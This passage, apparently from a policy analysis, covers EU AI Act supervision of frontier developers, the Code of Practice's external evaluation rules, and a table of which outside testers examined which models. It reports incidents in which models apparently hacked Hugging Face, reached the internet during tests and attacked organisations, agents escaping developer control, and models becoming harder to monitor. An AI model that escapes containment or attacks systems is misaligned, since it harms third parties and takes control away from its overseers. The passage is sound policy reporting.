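The best clue to what the AI Office expects is Mätzler's account of the August requests. He concluded that the Office expects providers to have signed the code or to be "complying with its three chapters another way". This is a lawyer's summary and may be looser than the Office's own wording. If it is accurate, the code has become the benchmark even for companies that rejected it, as developers feared when they argued over its text.

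For Meta, this could mean explaining how it fulfills the purpose of external evaluation. It might hire outside evaluators without signing the code, or argue that a separate internal team is independent enough. The second option would be harder to defend, because the team would still work for Meta.

xAI does not have this problem, because it signed the Safety and Security chapter.

### The incidents of summer 2026

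The Commission's most visible supervision so far has concerned two full signatories, OpenAI and Anthropic, because of what their models did. OpenAI disclosed in July that its models had hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Anthropic then disclosed that Claude had reached the internet during tests and attacked three organisations.

In October the Commission asked both companies for more information. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission asked how many incidents had occurred, where they had affected the EU and how the companies had changed their risk assessment and security. It also asked about reports that new models were becoming harder to monitor. The companies' replies arrived on 24 November, according to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic* (2026).

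In December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported, citing unnamed people, that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission had sent requests and was assessing the answers. Some earlier headlines had called those requests an investigation, but they were not a formal one.

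Any proceedings would raise the question of whether the Act covers models that a company is still testing. According to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, a Commission official told journalists that the Commission would not apply the rules during testing, but that the Act would apply if a model got out of the test environment and affected the EU market. Article 55 supports the Commission's position because it covers risks from a model's development. The companies could answer that the Act exempts research before a product reaches the market.

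External evaluation under the code might not have prevented such incidents, because a developer can use a new model internally before any outsider examines it. Outside testers can also introduce risks. According to KultureGeek, Claude got real internet access because of a configuration error at Irregular, a company that tested it for Anthropic. This supports the code's requirement that evaluators have appropriate security, although the problem was a model getting out of a test, not the leak of secrets that developers had warned about in 2025.

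Borak noted in August that Meta's models were also involved in hacking incidents. Virkkunen mentioned Meta and Google DeepMind in October when she described agents that had escaped their developers' control. The reported follow-up questions went only to OpenAI and Anthropic. That doesn't prove the Commission treated Meta more gently, because requests are not always public and the incidents may have differed in severity.

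### Who tested the models

In November 2025 the Future of Life Institute compared developers' external testing with the code's requirements as part of its AI Safety Index, a regular comparison of AI companies. It used company documents and developers' survey answers, so most of the information comes from the developers.

| Company and status | Model | Outside testers | When | Deepest access reported | Longest test |
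|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, full signatory | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | UK AI Security Institute, Apollo Research | Before release | API, without storage of the testers' content | About a week |
| OpenAI, full signatory | GPT-5 | Nine organisations, including METR, SecureBio and the British and American government institutes | Before release | API to a version without safety training or filters | Two to three weeks |
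| Google, full signatory | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Unnamed civil society and commercial organisations | Before release | API with safety filters off | Three to five weeks |
| xAI, one chapter | Grok 4 | Unnamed | Before broad internal use | API to a version without safety training or filters | More than five weeks |
| Meta, non-signatory | Llama 4 | None mentioned | Not known | Not known | Not known |

The figure for Anthropic's longest test comes from the research by Charnock and colleagues on evaluators' access.

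OpenAI disclosed the most about who tested its model and for what. SecureBio tested for biological risks, Pattern Labs for hacking, METR for sabotage and the ability to automate AI research, and Apollo Research for deception. Microsoft's red team was also among the nine testers, but it might not count as independent under the code because Microsoft is a major investor in OpenAI.

Google's outside testers chose their own methods, and Google paid them for their time. Google's experts then rated the severity of the model's outputs and wrote the reports. This resembles the division of labour in the final code, but the public has only Google's account of what the testers found.

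Evaluators' freedom to publish was also limited. At Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI, they could publish after the company had reviewed and possibly redacted their work. METR published its full report on GPT-5. OpenAI did not require approval to publish tests that evaluators had run independently on the released model. The reported practice was still more open than what developers had asked for in their joint paper.

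None of the four companies reported letting outsiders examine a model's weights or internal signals. All four gave outsiders access that Charnock and colleagues would mostly class as black-box. Two full signatories reported tests shorter than the code's suggested minimum of 20 business days, though the code allows shorter ones if the signatory can justify them. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both came out after the duties began.

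### Do signatories visibly do more than Meta?

For these models, two of the three full signatories named outside testers, the third described the testers' work, and xAI at least reported having commissioned some. The institute found nothing comparable for Meta.

The comparison can't show that signing caused the difference. Google, xAI and Meta released their models before the code was final, so Google and xAI were using outside testers before they signed. A company that already does so gives up less by signing. xAI, which signed only one chapter, also reported longer tests and deeper access than Google, which signed all three. But xAI did not name its testers, so outsiders can't check its account with them.

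The comparison is also dated. All five companies have since released newer models, and Meta has replaced Llama with Muse, so Meta's silence about external evaluators for Llama 4 is weak evidence of what it does now. It was weak evidence even in 2025, because a company can hire evaluators without announcing it.

Public documents also can't show whether the signatories complied with the code. The two testers that the institute listed for Claude Sonnet 4.5 examined whether the model might deceive people or act against its developers' wishes, which relates mainly to loss of control. For the code's other three specified risks, Anthropic may have used other evaluators, claimed an exemption or left a gap. The public can't tell which, but the AI Office can find out from the Model Report.

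Even the AI Office depends largely on what developers tell it. In an open letter to EU leaders in November 2026, several non-profits, members of the European Parliament and researchers pointed out that the most demanding duties rest on companies' own declarations. They asked the EU to build the capacity to check claims such as evaluation results, as Uuk reported. Two of the organisations, The Future Society and Pour Demain, had argued for stricter rules during the drafting, but their description is accurate. An external evaluator's report gives the AI Office a second account of a model, but the developer chooses the evaluator. Only an evaluation under Article 92 would avoid this dependence on developers, and the Commission has not announced one.

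### The voluntary commitments of September 2026

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to embedded third-party evaluators in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to match the commitment, according to the news agency ANI. Evaluators who work inside a company could see far more than testers with only API access, which is what developers had asked for in their joint paper of 2025. That paper would also have had the code encourage outside assessment only for developers without enough expertise of their own, which hardly describes Anthropic or OpenAI. Neither company is known to have endorsed the paper, so the pledges may not be a change of mind. They also leave each company to decide whether to use outside evaluators, as developers had wanted. Ten days before Amodei's essay, *Developers push for industry-led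 EU safety rules for frontier AI* (Borak, 2026) reported that Anthropic and Google DeepMind were arguing for industry-led safety standards alongside government oversight. A company can abandon a voluntary commitment without explaining itself to the AI Office, but if it signed the code's safety chapter, it must still use external evaluators or justify an exemption.
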